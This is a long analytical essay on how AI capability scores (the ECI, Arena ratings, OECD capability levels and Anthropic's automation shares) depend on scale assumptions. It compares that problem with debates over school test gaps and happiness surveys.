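Comparing models by price per index point has the same weakness as saying "12% more intelligent", because the result depends on the ratio between two scores. Suppose that Claude Opus 4.8 cost 20% more to run than MiniMax M3. It would be the worse buy per point on version 4.0, where it scored 12% higher, but the better one on version 4.1, where it scored 27% higher. The same reversal would occur for any price difference between 12% and 27%. If Opus cost several times as much, as the best models often do compared with open-weight ones, MiniMax would be the better buy per point on both versions, so the choice of version matters only in close cases.

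Price per point is a doubtful measure even within one edition of the index. It assumes that points add up the way kilograms of flour do, but a buyer who needs a model that scores 50 can't buy two that score 25 instead. A weak model at a very low price will look like excellent value per point even to a buyer whose task it can't do.

Artificial Analysis's own cost figures don't depend on any assumption about the spacing of scores. It divides the total cost of running a model through the index by the number of tasks to get an average cost per task. That average will change with a new set of tasks.

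The sound way to track prices over time is to fix a score and find the price of the cheapest model at or above it at each date. This method doesn't require index points to be equal units, because if the index is rescaled and the threshold is converted to match, the same models qualify at the same prices. A post discussed on the forum LessWrong uses the Artificial Analysis index this way, with separate trends for separate capability levels.

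The analysis is weakest in its early data. The post acknowledges that Artificial Analysis labels some scores, especially for older models, as estimates awaiting independent testing, and that the source of these estimates is unclear. YafahEdelman, who commented as one of the people behind the ECI, thought this deserved more attention because the first part of each trend line then rests on a source "we know nothing about". An error in these estimates would change the slope of the whole line. If an old model really scored 25 but is estimated at 30, its price is counted as the price of a score it never reached, and the calculated fall in prices since then is too steep or too shallow, depending on what the model cost.

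Tracking the price of a fixed capability level doesn't protect against a change of edition either. If the threshold is MiniMax M3's score, DeepSeek V4 Pro misses it by 3.2 points on version 4.0, so its price doesn't count. On version 4.1 it qualifies, and if it is the cheaper of the two, the measured price of that level falls on the day the new edition comes out. An analyst can prevent this by running every later model on the same edition, but top scores on an old edition eventually approach its maximum. The best models had 73 of 100 points by the end of version 3.0, and as scores get closer to the maximum, a fixed edition can show less about the models people most want to compare.

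## Policy reports: the US–China gap and the OECD's capability levels

Most officials learn about capability scores from annual reports that reduce a leaderboard to a sentence. One example is that the best American AI model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7%. The figure comes from the Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The Arena's scale, like the ECI, has no true zero, so the percentage depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point.

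### A lead of 2.7%

The Arena's ratings are of the Elo type, so the difference between two of them predicts how often each side will win. Under the usual formula, a model rated R_A should beat one rated R_B in this share of votes:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a 400-point lead gives about 91%.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes a yearly survey of AI called the AI Index. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* found that the top US model outperformed the best Chinese one by 9.26% in January 2024 and by only 1.70% in February 2025. The February figure is the 23-point difference between their ratings, 1,385 and 1,362, divided by the lower rating. The *AI Index Report 2026* puts the lead at 2.7% in March 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, from the Chinese company ByteDance,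 was rated 1,464.

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings. We can therefore add 1,000 to every rating, or subtract it, without changing a single prediction about votes, but the percentage changes a lot:

| Change to every rating | Top US model | Top Chinese model | US lead in percent | Share of votes the US model should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 55.6% |
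| Add 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 55.6% |
| Subtract 1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 55.6% |

The same published ratings give two different percentage gaps, depending on which model's rating is the divisor. The 2026 edition puts the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open-weight model in its list of highlights and 3.4% ahead in the text. The lead is 49 points in both places. Dividing it by the closed model's rating of 1,503 gives 3.3%, and dividing it by the open-weight model's rating of 1,454 gives 3.4%.

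The same gap in points also becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise over time. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which Stanford HAI reports as 15.2%. A 174-point lead over the best open-weight model of March 2026 would be 12%, though voters would prefer the leader just as often.

The vote shares are the better figures to quote because they measure how often people chose one model over the other, which doesn't depend on how the rating scale is numbered. Ratings on the chart in the 2025 edition start at 1,100, so a 9.26% lead in January 2024 was at least 102 points, and the top US model should have won about 65% of votes against the top Chinese one. That share fell to 53% in February 2025 and was 56% in March 2026, so the gap did narrow a great deal after January 2024.

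Stanford HAI also revised its earlier figures. The 2026 edition puts the February 2025 gap at 5 points (0.4%), with OpenAI's o1 at 1,405 and DeepSeek-R1 at 1,400. The 2025 edition had put it at 23 points, with a Google model as the US leader. The newer figures come from a version of the leaderboard that corrects for style, such as an answer's length and formatting, which may explain part of the change. On the revised figures, the US lead grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. The report's highlights call the gap "effectively closed", which is fair as a comparison with 2023 but leaves out the lead's recent growth.

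### How the percentage travels

The percentages spread quickly. In *Fortune*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that China had nearly closed the gap in AI bot performance, citing the shrinking difference in Arena scores. A United Nations University (UNU) page repeats that the top US model leads by "just 2.7%".

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a short version for policymakers, gives a similar figure for the whole field: the gap between the first and tenth models on the Arena fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in a year. Scientific American reported that the top model had "scored about 12% higher" than the tenth and later only 5% higher, which sounds like a comparison of exam marks. The top model's rating was 1,385, so a 5.4% gap is 71 points, which means voters should prefer it to the tenth model about 60% of the time.

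The Next Web (2026) wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%", from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in 2023. The new figure can't be meaningfully subtracted from the older ones, because they are differences in the share of test questions answered correctly, while it is a difference in ratings divided by a rating.

A like-for-like comparison is available in the 2025 edition, which gives these gaps in percentage points:

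| Test | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 17.5 | 0.3 |
| MMMU (questions with images) | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 31.6 | 3.7 |

These gaps can be counted in questions, a natural unit, but they narrow automatically as both sides approach full marks. Stanford HAI lists MMLU and HumanEval among the benchmarks that models have saturated. The Chinese models closed the smallest share of the gap on MMMU, which was still some way from its ceiling (the best model of 2024 scored 78.2%). Some of the convergence on the other tests is therefore probably a ceiling effect, though we can't tell how much from the table.

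Votes can run into a similar limit. If most people ask questions that both models answer well, they will split their votes evenly however far apart the models are on harder work. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. Arena users did not prefer GPT-5 to the older GPT-4o, yet GPT-5 scored 99.6% on a high-school mathematics competition where GPT-4o scored 42%. GPT-5 also had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 26 minutes, while GPT-4o reached that rate only on tasks that take 2 minutes.

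Some of the experts Hobbs and colleagues consulted thought many users wouldn't notice such gains because they don't ask for complex code or competition mathematics. Users also disliked GPT-5's more reserved tone. Two models can therefore score equally on the Arena but differ thirteenfold in time horizon. A government worried about AI in cyber operations or weapons research would be looking at the wrong gap, whether it read the Arena lead as a percentage or as a vote share.

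Developers can also adapt to the Arena. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argue that a developer who can privately test several variants of a model will end up with an inflated rating. That year, critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, and Meta disputed some of these claims.

### Two ways to count months

A lead in months is easier to understand than a lead in points, and it runs from one date to another. Only one of the two common ways to calculate it gives the same result if the scores are replaced with different numbers in the same order.

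The safe way to measure the gap is to count the days between the release of the follower's model and the release of the leading side's first model that scored at least as high. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, now has an Arena rating of 1,400. OpenAI had released o1, rated 1,405, on 17 December 2024. China's lag was therefore at least 34 days, and longer if an earlier American model had already reached 1,400. Relabelling the ratings does not change either date, as shown earlier for OpenAI and Anthropic on the ECI.

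The shortcut is to divide the gap in points by the number of points the frontier gains in a year. For the 39-point Arena gap of March 2026, that means choosing a pace. The best US rating rose 98 points in the 415 days between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. At that pace 39 points are worth about five and a half months. Measured from GPT-4 in March 2023, the best rating rose 181 points in 35 months, and the same gap is worth about seven and a half. (Either figure makes a stronger impression than 2.7%, though all three describe the same two ratings.)

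Even with the period fixed, the shortcut depends on the spacing of the scores, because it divides a gap in one part of the scale by a speed measured over another. OpenAI and Anthropic supply a test, since their ECI scores and release dates are known. On 23 April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Opus 4.7 by 5 points, and OpenAI's own pace since GPT-5 had been 15.9 points a year. These are the lags on the ECI and on the two relabelled scales used before:

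| Method | ECI | 2^(ECI/5) | ln(ECI − 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's lead divided by its pace since GPT-5 | 114 days | 164 days | 104 days |
| Time between OpenAI reaching 160 and Anthropic reaching 160 | 47 days | 47 days | 47 days |

The estimated delay in the first row varies by two months depending on the scale. It is also more than twice Anthropic's actual delay, because dividing the gap by the average pace assumes that the follower improves steadily, and Anthropic closed the gap in a single release.

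Another version of the shortcut draws a trend line through the frontier and converts each score to the date when the line reaches it. This can place a model ahead of the frontier even when that model was the frontier. For example, a line that rises 15 points a year and passes through GPT-5 reaches 142.5 on 6 February 2025. OpenAI reached that score 51 days earlier, on 17 December 2024, with o1, which was then the best model in the world. The method gives every model a lag, including models whose scores fall between two records, but it measures that lag from a line that is straight only in ECI points.

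Counting from release dates, though, magnifies small errors in the scores whenever the top score isn't rising. GPT-4 held the ECI record from March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus beat it in early March 2024. If a Chinese model scores a tenth of a point below GPT-4, its lag runs from March 2023. If the next edition of the index puts that model a tenth of a point above GPT-4, its lag runs from March 2024 and is nearly a year shorter. The shortcut's estimate would barely change.

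A careful report would give the lag at several scores, rather than a single figure such as "seven months behind," and say which lags would change if each score were off by a point or two. It should also give the measurement date, because the lag grows by a day each day the follower releases nothing and can then shrink by months on the day it releases a new model.

### Five levels in nine domains

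The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI on five whole-number levels for each of nine human abilities. Each level has a short description of what a system at that level can do accurately and consistently. According to a summary of the OECD's report, more than 50 experts worked on the indicators over five years, and the abilities hardest for AI are towards the top of each scale. The OECD's aims include making the indicators easy to understand and relevant to policy.

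The OECD overview placed language at level 3, where systems reliably understand and produce meaning, reason about social and logical matters, and handle text, speech and images. Like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, the levels are ordered descriptions rather than counts, but level 5 also represents roughly human-level performance. Neither the order nor this fixed point at the top makes the step from level 2 to level 3 the same size as the step from level 3 to level 4.

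Hobbs and colleagues use the indicators to describe where AI might be in 2030. They set out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and assign a level in every domain for each:

| Domain | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | 2030, slows | 2030, continues | 2030, accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
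| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **Domains at level 3 or above** | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| **Domains at level 4 or above** | 0 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| **Domains at level 5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

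The paper doesn't make the count in the last three rows. Under its levels, Hobbs and colleagues print a row headed "Change from 2025", which they calculate by subtraction. If progress continues, language gains +1, social interaction +1 and problem solving +2. But the levels could equally well be numbered 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7, which keeps the same order, so these gains don't show that problem solving improves twice as much as language. With the new numbers, language gains 1, social interaction 3 and problem solving 4. A minister can safely use the row only to see how many descriptions a domain will have moved past.

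In the scenario where progress slows, some domains have a change of "<1". On a scale of five descriptions, this can only mean that systems improve without meeting the next description, which would be clearer in words than as a fraction. The levels under the heading "2025" also reflect AI performance in late 2024.

Hobbs and colleagues rightly print the nine domain levels side by side instead of averaging them. Which scenario has the higher average could depend on how the levels are numbered. Two of the paper's eight variants are a world of simple robots, with language at level 4 and everything else at 3, and a world of digital-only AI, with five domains at 4, two at 3 and the two physical ones at 2. The average level is 3.1 for the robots and 3.3 for the digital-only AI. Renumbering the five levels as 1, 2, 5, 6 and 7 keeps their order but puts the robots ahead, 5.1 to 4.9.

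The order of the four main scenarios is much more reliable. In every domain, the level reached if progress accelerates is at least as high as if it continues, which is at least as high as if it slows, and so on. No renumbering of the levels or weighting of the domains can reverse that order. The paper's broadest message, that governments should prepare for anything from a plateau to systems that broadly surpass people, therefore requires only that the levels be in order. The OECD says the work also contributed to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

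Several members of the OECD's expert group criticized this ordering while the scenarios were still in draft. They said the scenarios followed "a largely linear progression" of rising capabilities and left out other variables, according to a summary by OECD (2025). "Linear" here means along a single path from less to more. The published variants, in which memory, social skill or robotics falls behind the rest, address part of the criticism.

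### What the scenarios extrapolate

Hobbs and colleagues assigned the levels on the basis of literature, interviews and judgement, not a trend line. The only extrapolation is in an annex, and it uses METR's task lengths for seven kinds of work, including software, web navigation and self-driving cars. Extrapolating only the task lengths is sensible, because doubling is meaningful for a length of time but not for a level.

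The annex also defines "continues" precisely. In the main text, progress from 2025 to 2030 in that scenario is "as remarkable" as from 2020 to 2025, which compares two distances that five ordered levels can't measure. In the annex, progress continues if the doubling time of the task length stays the same (seven months for software), slows if each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and accelerates if each comes 10% faster. The unit of progress is therefore a doubling, as it is when METR's horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis.

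The paper calls the 10% "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling is 10% faster than the last, the world of the accelerating scenario arrives in 2030. At 30% it arrives in 2027, at 3% in 2034, and with no acceleration in 2037. The assumed acceleration can therefore move the date by ten years, and the levels can't narrow this range because they are used only to describe the endpoint.

Converting minutes into longer units can also introduce errors. The extrapolation stops at 43,830 minutes, described as roughly one month. That is a month of 24-hour days, but METR's task lengths measure working time. A person works about 167 hours in a month, so a task of that length would take one person more than four months.

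An extrapolated task length has the advantage that events can contradict it. If progress stalls, the paper projects that software agents in mid-2030 will manage tasks of about four hours at 50% success, double the length in its data. The paper uses information up to October 2025. By its publication in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and even the lower end of METR's wide interval was above five. Progress could still plateau, but at a higher level than in the paper's scenario. The level scores can't be checked in this way until experts grade the systems again.

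### Counting the tasks at a level

Anthropic has a measure that also uses ordered levels, but it reports a share of work. According to Globaia, the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run. Each month it rates how much of each kind Claude does, on Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). The headline figure is the share of the work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does most of the task from a high-level request and a person approves the result. That share was 26% in August 2026.

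Ordered levels fully support a statistic of this kind. If L is the level of a task, k the level of interest and g any relabelling that keeps the order, then

$$L \ge k \quad\text{exactly when}\quad g(L) \ge g(k)$$

so the same tasks count towards the share whatever numbers the levels carry. The share itself is on a ratio scale, with a true zero at no tasks. It went from 12% in May to 26% in August, and one can say without any further assumption that it more than doubled. An average level would not allow this. A rise in the average from 2 to 3 could come from many tasks moving a little or a few moving a lot, and its size would depend on the numbering.

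The whole distribution is more informative than the share at any one level. In August 2025, most of the work was at the level where AI assists. A year later, AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of it, and none was fully automated. The share at the top level therefore shows no progress, while the share at or above the collaboration level shows almost all of it. If the share at or above at least one level has risen and none has fallen, the average has risen under any numbering that keeps the levels in order, and it is safe to say the work is "more automated than last year". Any claim about how much more has to specify a level.

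Apart from any problems with scales, the share of work that Claude leads depends on how Anthropic divided up the work and how much each kind of task counts. If Anthropic split one kind that Claude leads into ten and counted each equally, the share would rise though nobody's job had changed. The remaining tasks may also be the hardest to hand over. In a separate Epoch AI map of 62 tasks at leading AI companies, which Globaia reproduces, AI already leads in writing code and launching training runs. Choosing what to work on and allocating computing power are still at level 1, where AI helps people think but people decide. Going from 26% to 52% could therefore be much harder than going from 13% to 26%.

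The ratings are also uncertain, mostly at the boundaries between levels. Anthropic had Claude rate the tasks and, Globaia reports, checked the results against its employees' own ratings. The two matched in 59% of cases and differed by more than one level in 3%. Two employees who rated the same task chose the same level 35% of the time, so a task's level is partly a matter of opinion. A one-level error changes the share of work that Claude leads only if it crosses the line between collaborating and leading. At least 64% of the work was at the collaborating level in August, so if a tenth of that work belonged a level higher, the reported 26% share led by Claude would be more than 6 points too low. If a tenth of the work counted as led belonged a level lower, the share would be 2.6 points too high.

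The monthly figures from March to August were 1, 3, 12, 14, 22 and 26%. The share rose by 9 points in one month and 2 in the next, which is too uneven to show whether the rise is speeding up or slowing down. The figures also don't measure the pace of progress, which is the subject of the question in Anthropic's safety policy, because Claude could lead a quarter of the work without making the whole much faster if people remain the bottleneck in the rest.

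## How unequal the units could plausibly be

An order-preserving relabelling can give the ratio of two speeds any positive value, so showing that one could reverse a particular comparison proves little. It matters more how odd the relabelling would have to be. METR estimated that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that speed-up disappears if a point gained since then is worth about 0.53 of an earlier one. Defenders of equal units have several reasons for thinking that points can't be that uneven. Economists have had the same argument about school tests and happiness surveys, and the standard they arrived at also applies to AI.

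### One curve for every benchmark

Epoch AI's formula fixes the spacing between index points only if every benchmark follows the same logistic curve. In that case, only the zero and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, which is the most direct defence of treating the points as equal units.

Benchmark curves probably differ in shape. Suppose a model solves every task below its own level and fails the rest. Its score is then the share of tasks below that level, so the shape of the curve depends on how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Many middling tasks, with a few easy and a few hard ones, give the S-shape that the formula assumes. If half the tasks are school exercises and half are research problems, the curve rises, stalls at 50% for a while, and rises again.

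We can test part of the assumption without knowing any model's capability. Write ℓ for the logarithm of a model's odds of success. Under the formula, its values on two benchmarks A and B obey

$$\ell_A = \frac{\alpha_A}{\alpha_B}\,\ell_B + \alpha_A(D_B - D_A)$$

where α is a benchmark's slope and D its difficulty. Capability has dropped out. If we plot each model's ℓ on ARC-AGI against its ℓ on WeirdML, the points should scatter around a straight line with a slope of about 2.6 (0.21 divided by 0.08). A clear bend would show that the two benchmarks don't share the logistic shape.

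Small departures from the logistic curve would be hard to see. Epoch AI starts by assuming that scores near 50% typically differ from the curve by about 10 percentage points, then revises that figure for each benchmark to fit the data. A benchmark with a slightly different shape can therefore look like a noisy one. The main alternative to the logistic curve, the cumulative bell curve, stays within about one percentage point of it when the two are matched, so we may never be able to tell from the results which is right.

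How much would a different curve change the conclusions? Take a deliberately bad case, in which models made all their earlier gains by going from 50% to 80% on one benchmark, and all their later gains by going from 80% to 95% on the same benchmark. Here is how several curves compare the two rises:

| Curve | Later rise ÷ earlier rise | Worth of a later index point, earlier point = 1 | METR's 1.9 becomes |
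|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.12 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Cumulative bell curve | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.6 |
| Lopsided, approaching 100% quickly (complementary log-log) | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| Lopsided, approaching 100% slowly (log-log) | 1.30 | 1.15 | 2.2 |
| Straight line | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.8 |

Only the straight line passes the break-even value of 0.53, and it poorly describes benchmarks with a few very hard tasks at the end. Swapping curves should also have a much smaller effect than the table shows, because the index combines dozens of benchmarks, and models near the top of one are in the middle of another. If the benchmarks' difficulties are evenly spread and their slopes similar, every stretch of the scale falls on the same parts of the curves, so a wrong curve distorts every stretch equally and the ratios between them stay correct. So even critics who reject equal units can regard the choice of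 curve as a minor worry.

That reassurance holds if all the benchmarks share *some* curve. If newer benchmarks have differently shaped curves from older ones, swapping one curve for another across all of them won't reveal the error. The rough estimate for the 2024 speed-up, in which the index only partly corrected for steeper new tests, put a later point at 0.75 of an earlier one. That is a bigger distortion than swapping the logistic curve for the bell curve gives, even in the bad case.

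### Straight trends and outside quantities

The best scores have risen in nearly a straight line, as they might if the units were equal, but this isn't evidence for the scale, because a suitable change of scale would straighten any smooth rising trend. It is also circular to choose a scale because progress looks steady on it and then use that scale to conclude that progress is steady.

A better version of this argument is that scientists choose scales that make laws simple. Poincaré argued in 1898 that people define equal intervals of time so that the laws of mechanics are as simple as possible. This works for time because one choice of clock simplifies the motion of planets, pendulums and falling stones at once. The equivalent for AI would be a spacing of scores that straightened many separate trends together. But in the public ECI data, a scale that makes OpenAI's trend straight puts a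 bend in Anthropic's, because Anthropic was slower than OpenAI up to a score of 142.5 and faster above it.

Index scores also predict things outside the index, such as METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue. This is evidence that the scores track something real, but not that their units are equal, since an index with differently spaced points would predict the same quantities equally well if the formula were adjusted to match. It would help if the outside quantities all implied the same spacing, but they imply different spacings.

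Measured in minutes of task length or dollars of revenue, each index point is worth 15% to 17% more than the one before. Measured in doublings of task length or percentage growth in Anthropic's revenue, a later point is worth 0.67 to 1.4 times as much as an earlier one, according to the estimates so far. That would change METR's 1.9-fold speed-up to between 1.3-fold and 2.7-fold. Measured by what Arena voters notice, recent points may be worth almost nothing. Only the Arena scale would eliminate the speed-up, and it is a strange scale for judging whether AI is accelerating AI research.

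### Football numbers and raffle tickets

Some statisticians reject the question of whether units are equal. The psychometrician Frederic Lord made their case in a humorous story, *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (1953). A professor runs a vending machine that sells numbers for football shirts, and the first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. He consults a statistician, who averages them and finds that so low an average would almost never occur by chance. The professor objects that the numbers only identify the players, so they shouldn't be added. The statistician replies that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

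The statistician in Lord's story is right about the question he was asked, whether the machine had dealt out numbers fairly, because that question is only about the numbers. Fitting lines is likewise a reasonable way to test whether the line through the best ECI scores became steeper in 2024, since that is a claim about published numbers. But Lord's story doesn't help show that AI progress sped up in 2024, which is a claim about the models, any more than the first-years' low average shows that they are worse at football.

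*Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) argues that a scale's type depends on what someone wants to know and isn't fixed by the data. In its example, guests at a reception got consecutively numbered raffle tickets at the door, and the winning number was 126. One guest compared it with her ticket to see whether she had won, which uses the number as a name. She then remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, which uses it as a count. Someone holding ticket 56 could see that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order.

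Whether ECI points can be treated as equal units depends on the question. A buyer choosing the better of two models needs only their order. Someone predicting ARC-AGI scores can also compare differences in points if the formula fits, because equal leads then multiply the odds on that benchmark by equal factors. This dependence on the question is the best general defence of index arithmetic, but it means that whoever makes a claim has to specify the question. Anyone who says progress is "twice as fast" needs a question for which equal points are the right unit, such as how quickly a model's odds on a fixed set of benchmarks are multiplying.

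The psychologist Joel Michell takes the opposite view. In *Quantitative Science and the Definition of Measurement in Psychology* (1997), he argues that psychologists built instruments to measure attributes they had only assumed were quantities. For an attribute to be a quantity, its differences must stand in definite ratios to one another. An attribute can have an order without meeting this condition. We can often say which of two people is the better neighbour, but it doesn't follow that there is an amount by which she is better.

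If general capability is like that, nobody can say how unequal ECI points are, because there is no underlying quantity to compare them with. Defenders of item response theory answer that fitting a model does test whether ability is a quantity, together with the model's other assumptions, because a bad fit would count against all of them. But a good fit wouldn't decide between the ECI and an exponential relabelling of it, which fits equally well. Michell's objection seems right about "general capability" in the abstract, but it has less force once someone says what a point is supposed to be worth, such as an hour of work or a doubling of revenue, because those are quantities even if capability isn't.

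### The gap in school test scores

American researchers have long asked whether the gap in test scores between Black and white children grows during the first years of school. The answer bears on whether schools are to blame. Third-graders score much higher than kindergartners, so a claim that the gap grows compares different parts of the scale, as does a claim that AI progress is accelerating. Test-makers build the school scale by linking tests for different grades, much as the ECI links old benchmarks to new ones, and the choice of linking method can affect whether the gaps between children widen or shrink as they get older.

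Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3*, relabelled reading scores from two large national surveys of children without changing their order. In one survey, plausible relabellings turned a growing Black-white gap into a shrinking one. In the other, they greatly reduced the gap's growth in the early school years. Bond and Lang report that if only the order of the scores is fixed, the data are consistent with anything from a small gap that declines after kindergarten to a gap that is absent at first and grows later.

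Bond and Lang then tried to tie the scores to an outcome outside the test. *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test Score Gap in Grades K-7* converts each score into the average amount of schooling that children with that score in that grade eventually completed. The gap is then measured in years of education, which are equal units. On this scale the Black-white gap still grew rapidly in the early years, particularly in reading.

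But the growth came from errors in the scores. Some low scorers are good readers who had a bad day, and they tend to stay in school longer than other low scorers. They raise the average schooling for a low score, and lucky high scorers lower the average for a high one, so the new scale places the children too close together and understates the gap. After correcting for this, Bond and Lang found a large gap that was roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade, as we would expect if the tests for the youngest children were the noisiest.

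Converting ECI points into revenue or hours of work carries the same risk. Models tested on few benchmarks, often the newest ones, have uncertain scores. If their scores have larger errors than those of older models, the conversion will understate recent progress more than past progress, and a real speed-up will look too small.

### How much skew reverses a finding about happiness

Surveys usually ask people to pick from a few answers, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy". In Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, the central point is that these answers almost never settle which of two groups is happier on average. Suppose happiness in each group follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If we relabel each level of happiness h as e^{ch}, with c positive, we stretch the top of the scale and the group's mean becomes

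$$e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2}$$

When the relabelling stretches the top of the scale, a group's spread raises its mean. If group 1 has the higher μ and group 2 the larger σ, group 2 overtakes once c exceeds 2(μ₁ − μ₂)/(σ₂² − σ₁²). With means of 0.6 and 0.5 and variances of 0.8 and 1.0, the threshold is c = 1. If the group with the higher mean also has the larger spread, stretching the bottom of the scale reverses the ranking instead. The ranking survives both kinds of relabelling only if the spreads are exactly equal.

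To judge how extreme such relabellings are, Bond and Lang (2018), in an empirical companion with the same title, compared the resulting skew with that of income and wealth in the United States. Their results show how differently findings can hold up:

- Assuming bell curves, a one-point rise in unemployment hurt average life satisfaction in European countries as much as a 1.73-point rise in inflation. A mild relabelling (c = 0.375) made the two equally harmful. The same amount of skew in the other direction made unemployment about twice as harmful as inflation.
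- Nigeria came out as the happiest country under a relabelling that gave the average country as much skew as American wealth, and as the least happy under its mirror image.
- Average happiness in the United States fell slightly as incomes rose between 1973 and 2006, an example of the Easterlin paradox. Stretching the bottom of the scale made the fall disappear at about a third of the skew of American incomes. It took slightly more than the full skew of incomes to turn it into a statistically significant rise.

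Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, replied that a reversal usually requires people to use the answers in a strongly uneven way, and that they probably don't. They reworked the American example using only the three answers. As incomes rose, the share of "very happy" people fell by 0.054 for each unit of the logarithm of income, and the share of "not too happy" people fell by 0.025. The change in average happiness is then

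$$-0.054\,(h_3 - h_2) + 0.025\,(h_2 - h_1)$$

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the values of the three answers from worst to best. With equal steps, average happiness falls. With unrounded figures, the fall vanishes when the lower step is 2.11 times as big as the upper one, so that the upper step is worth 0.47 of the lower. This is the same kind of number as the break-even stretch for a slope ratio.

Kaiser and Vendrik allow that a ratio of 2.11 may be plausible. But they find that even if the upper step shrinks to nothing, the resulting rise in happiness isn't statistically distinguishable from no change. In German survey data, they find reversals impossible or implausible for almost all the standard variables, such as those describing people's circumstances.

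Their test for impossibility explains why AI trends are more fragile than most survey results. If unemployment, say, lowers the share of people above every cut-off on the scale, or raises it at every cut-off, no relabelling can reverse the result. Similar reasoning limits how far relabelling can change the ratio of two effects. For a speed-up in AI, the cut-offs are scores, and the best score passes each of them only once. No cut-off is passed in both periods, so the ratio of progress between them can take any positive value. Survey researchers can often show that a finding survives every relabelling, but this is never possible when comparing two periods on one rising trend, so the comparison has to rest on which relabellings are plausible.

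### The same standard applied to AI

Kaiser and Lepinteur collected direct evidence on how unequal the steps of a survey scale could plausibly be. They showed 1,127 people in the United States and Britain a slider for each answer on a scale from 0 to 10, and asked them to space the sliders the way they had understood the answers. In their preferred calculation, the average unevenness was 0.17, on the measure that runs from 0 (equal steps) to 1 (one step covers everything). Sliders in random positions would average about 0.3.

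We can put the relabellings of AI scores on the same measure. METR's comparison covers about 53 points, 24 before October 2025 and 29 after. Divided into ten equal blocks, to match the ten steps of the survey scale, they give:

| Relabelling | Unevenness | METR's 1.9 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Points lose about half their worth abruptly in October 2025 | 0.11 | 1.0 |
| Each point is worth 2.5% less than the one below | 0.13 | 1.0 |
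| Points become minutes of task length, doubling every 5 points | 0.53 | about 90 |

(The 0.53 in the last row is a measure of unevenness and only happens to match the break-even value.)

Converting index points to task length is by far the largest distortion anyone has seriously proposed. Over 15 points, it makes the last point worth about eight times the first. METR's acceleration would disappear if the value of a point instead fell by a factor of only about 1.5 over the same range. Because the conversion makes later points worth more, it makes the acceleration look much larger and gives no reason to doubt it.

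The unevenness needed to cancel the speed-up is less than the average survey respondent showed, so it isn't extreme by that standard. But respondents' departures from equal steps mostly varied from person to person, whereas cancelling the speed-up requires later points to become worth less, either steadily or all at once on the right date. If the ten blocks were as uneven as the average respondent's steps but arranged at random, a rough calculation puts the average worth of a later point between 0.7 and 1.4 times that of an earlier one about two thirds of the time. It falls below 0.53 about one time in 25. The slope ratio would be 2 or more a little under half the time.

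This estimate borrows a figure from people filling in questionnaires, who can be asked how they understood the scale. Benchmarks have no equivalent check. There are also specific reasons to expect a drift, such as steeper new tests and the index's bias towards work a computer can check. Still, each estimate with some evidence behind it (0.75 for steeper tests, 0.67 to 1.4 for outside quantities) leaves METR's ratio above 1 on its own. Together, they could cancel the speed-up, since independent distortions of 0.75 and 0.67 multiply to 0.5. An acceleration is still the most plausible reading, but 1.9 is too rough a figure to compare with a threshold of 2.

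### What to report, and what it costs

The easiest improvement is to state the scale assumption beside the number. METR's result would read: "The index rose 1.9 times as fast, counting every point as equal; the speed-up disappears if points gained since October 2025 are worth about half as much as earlier ones." The second clause matters more because readers can compare it with how unequal they think the points are. Journalists will probably shorten the longer sentence, though, and readers may mistake "about half" for an estimate of what recent points are worth, when it is only the value at which the speed-up would disappear.

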